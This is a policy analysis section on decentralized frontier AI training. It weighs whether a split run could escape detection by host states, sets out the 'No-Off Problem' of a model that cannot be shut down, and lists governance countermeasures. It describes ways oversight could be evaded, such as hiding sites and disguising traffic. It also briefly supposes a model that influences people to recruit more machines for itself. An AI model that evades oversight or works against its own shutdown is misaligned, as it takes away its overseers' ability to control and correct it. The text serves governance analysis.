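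### Could a frontier run go unrecognized by every host?

Five premises must all be true for a frontier training run to take place without any country hosting a recognizable frontier run. The evidence for them depends on whether the developer uses a few large sites or thousands of small ones.

| Premise | A few large sites | Thousands of small sites |
|---|---|---|
| The run can be split | Well supported | Untested at this scale |
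| Each part looks ordinary to its host | Partly supported | Plausible |
| The chips can be obtained | True for about a dozen companies | Doubtful for open networks this decade |
| No state with power over the developer, its staff or its suppliers objects | Depends on politics | Depends on politics |
| The result can be used | Well supported | Supported for smaller models |

#### Splitting the run

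NVIDIA's training across two distant sites lost little speed, and Google's DiLoCo experiments with a few replicas lost little quality. Nobody has publicly completed a frontier training run across borders, but given these results, distance alone seems unlikely to prevent one.

There is no comparable evidence for thousands of sites, and in small models the penalty was already severe with 128 replicas.

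#### Looking ordinary

Small sites are easier to overlook, but the case for splitting a frontier run is strongest for large sites, so the two premises support each other less than they seem to. Six sites with 8,000 chips each would be a compromise. At one to two kilowatts per chip, each site would draw 8 to 16 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data center. The host country would know the building existed and might assume it served ordinary customers.

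This becomes harder as frontier runs grow. Nesov guessed that training a large Anthropic model planned for 2027 would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 7.5 times as much as the example. Completing that run across six sites in the same number of days would take 60,000 chips and 60 to 120 megawatts at each site. Each site would have more computing capacity than 100,000 H100s, the level above which Scher and colleagues think hiding is difficult. The host could still mistake the site's purpose, but only if it had no right to ask or chose not to.

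#### Obtaining the chips

The largest AI companies already have enough chips. Epoch AI thinks an open network is unlikely to attract enough of them before 2030. A new company with enough money could buy or rent the chips, but its suppliers would know about the orders. Treaty monitoring of chip factories would make it much harder to get enough chips, wherever the buyer planned to put them.

#### Avoiding objections from other states

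Countries other than the hosts also have power over a run. The developer's home government can demand documents and question executives. The United States can restrict sales by Nvidia, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands have similar power over TSMC and ASML. Employees are subject to the laws of the countries where they live. The United States could know exactly what was happening even if all six hosts failed to recognize the run.

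Splitting a run among hosts does little to remove this power. If the relevant governments approve of the run, the developer has no reason to hide it from them. Oversight is harder when a government secretly supports the run in violation of a treaty, which Scher and colleagues consider one of the main threats to their proposal. Such a government could protect the developer and obstruct investigations within its borders. A domestic supply of advanced chips would also make it less dependent on other countries.

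#### Using the result

After a DiLoCo run, every site could use the model without exchanging weights again. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small deployments could together use as much computation as one large deployment while each stayed too small to detect. This supports the premise that sites could use the model privately without being detected.

An unusually capable model would be harder to hide once it was in public use, because customers would notice it. The developer would have to explain where it came from, and selling it in Europe would bring it under the AI Act. Keeping it secret would mean giving up much of the revenue that normally pays for frontier training. A government that wanted the model for military or intelligence work might accept that loss, but most companies could not.

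The premises are most plausible together for a wealthy company or a state that uses a few large sites and has the support of the governments that supply it. This is a serious gap in oversight, but exploiting it requires far more than a good algorithm. For an open network of strangers, the premises about scale and chips are still the weakest.

### The No-Off Problem

Even after a run is found, it may be impossible to stop. Alexander Long of Pluralis named this the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). Long considers a model that participants train and run together, with each machine holding only a part. Such a model keeps working as long as enough machines remain online to hold all its parts, whereas a few people at a company can order its data centers switched off.

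Suppose a model has 7 stages with 16 copies each, and authorities shut down machines at random. The formula for the chance that one country hosts a complete model also gives the chance that a complete model survives.

| Machines shut down | Chance that a complete model survives |
|---|---|
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 2% |

With DiLoCo, a single surviving replica would be enough. In either case the model would run much more slowly with fewer machines, and further training might become impractical.

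Payments make the problem worse. Long points out that a valuable model earns money for its participants, who would lose income by leaving. Newcomers would also give up a chance to profit by staying out. If the model could influence people, it might recruit more machines itself. Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

Outsiders could try to stop a dangerous open run by joining it and submitting bad updates to spoil the training. Better checks on participants' work would make the run more reliable, but they would also block this emergency measure. According to Long, physically disrupting the network might then be the only option left.

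Kryś and colleagues share the concern and compare it with the risk from published weights. Nobody can take back published weights, but running the model for many users requires specialized chips, usually in large data centers, where governments can still intervene. A network in which participants run the model on their own machines could remove that option too.

So far, the problem is mostly hypothetical. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis all ran services that their training runs depended on, and each could have stopped its run by turning those services off. Organizers want to remove the need for such central services because they can fail or give one party too much control. If organizers succeed, the problem will become more serious.

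### The case for spreading power

Long argues that decentralization would nevertheless reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. If a few companies own the leading models, they gain great economic power and influence over what people believe. The paper gives the example of AI tutors. If students everywhere ask the same few models about history or economics, the owners of those models can shape how a generation sees the world.

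Many smaller countries cannot afford to train frontier models and would have to use models designed elsewhere, under rules made by other governments. By contributing chips to a shared run, they could gain part ownership and a say in the model's design. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) similarly argues that networks of smaller groups could train capable models if consumer hardware could do useful parts of the work. In that view, the technology's purpose is to weaken the bottleneck that compute governance relies on.

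Long also expects more transparency, because participants would know the training data and methods, which companies usually keep secret. Researchers could then more easily look for the causes of dangerous behavior. Shared ownership might reduce the pressure to race ahead of competitors, and many people would have to agree to changes to the model.

Kryś and colleagues add that training across sites could help protect privacy. With suitable methods, hospitals, carmakers or individuals who do not want to hand their data to an AI company could contribute to a model while keeping the data on their own machines. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending sensitive data abroad.

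Existing projects only partly support the case that decentralized training spreads power. Decentralizing the machines can spread power only if control over the run is decentralized too. Covenant-72B's participants had no say in the model's design or training data. With the Pluralis method for protecting weights, the public might know how a model was trained without being able to examine the model itself.

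Kryś and colleagues suggest asking how much decentralization adds to existing risk, and they do not take a side on whether it is good overall. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene.

### Countermeasures

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that rules built around large clusters must also be able to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. The recommended countermeasures are:

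- **Whistleblowing.** Protection and rewards encourage employees to report a run that their company has not declared.
- **Chip tracking.** Authorities follow chips from the factory to their owners and can notice when one buyer accumulates many of them.
- **Forensic accounting.** Investigators trace payments for chips, electricity and rented computing power, which can link sites that appear to have different owners.
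- **Memory and compute thresholds for clusters.** Owners have to register clusters that could hold or train a large model, even if the clusters are much smaller than a frontier data center.

The first three rely on staff, purchases and spending, which splitting a run doesn't reduce. They can also work across borders if governments share what they find. Memory thresholds are most useful against methods such as DiLoCo, because every site needs enough memory for a full replica of the model, however slowly it trains.

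*The Closing Window* (2026) describes limiting memory in unmonitored clusters as a possible first response. If that were not enough, governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but tracking would become harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for traffic that suggests distributed training, although a skilled developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for such projects directly.

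Monitoring the chips themselves would depend less on where they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, and they hope engineers could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years. Until then, inspectors need to find the chips and get physical access to them.

Governments would also have to trace chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so these older chips would matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them. Each year without tracking adds to the number that authorities would later have to find.
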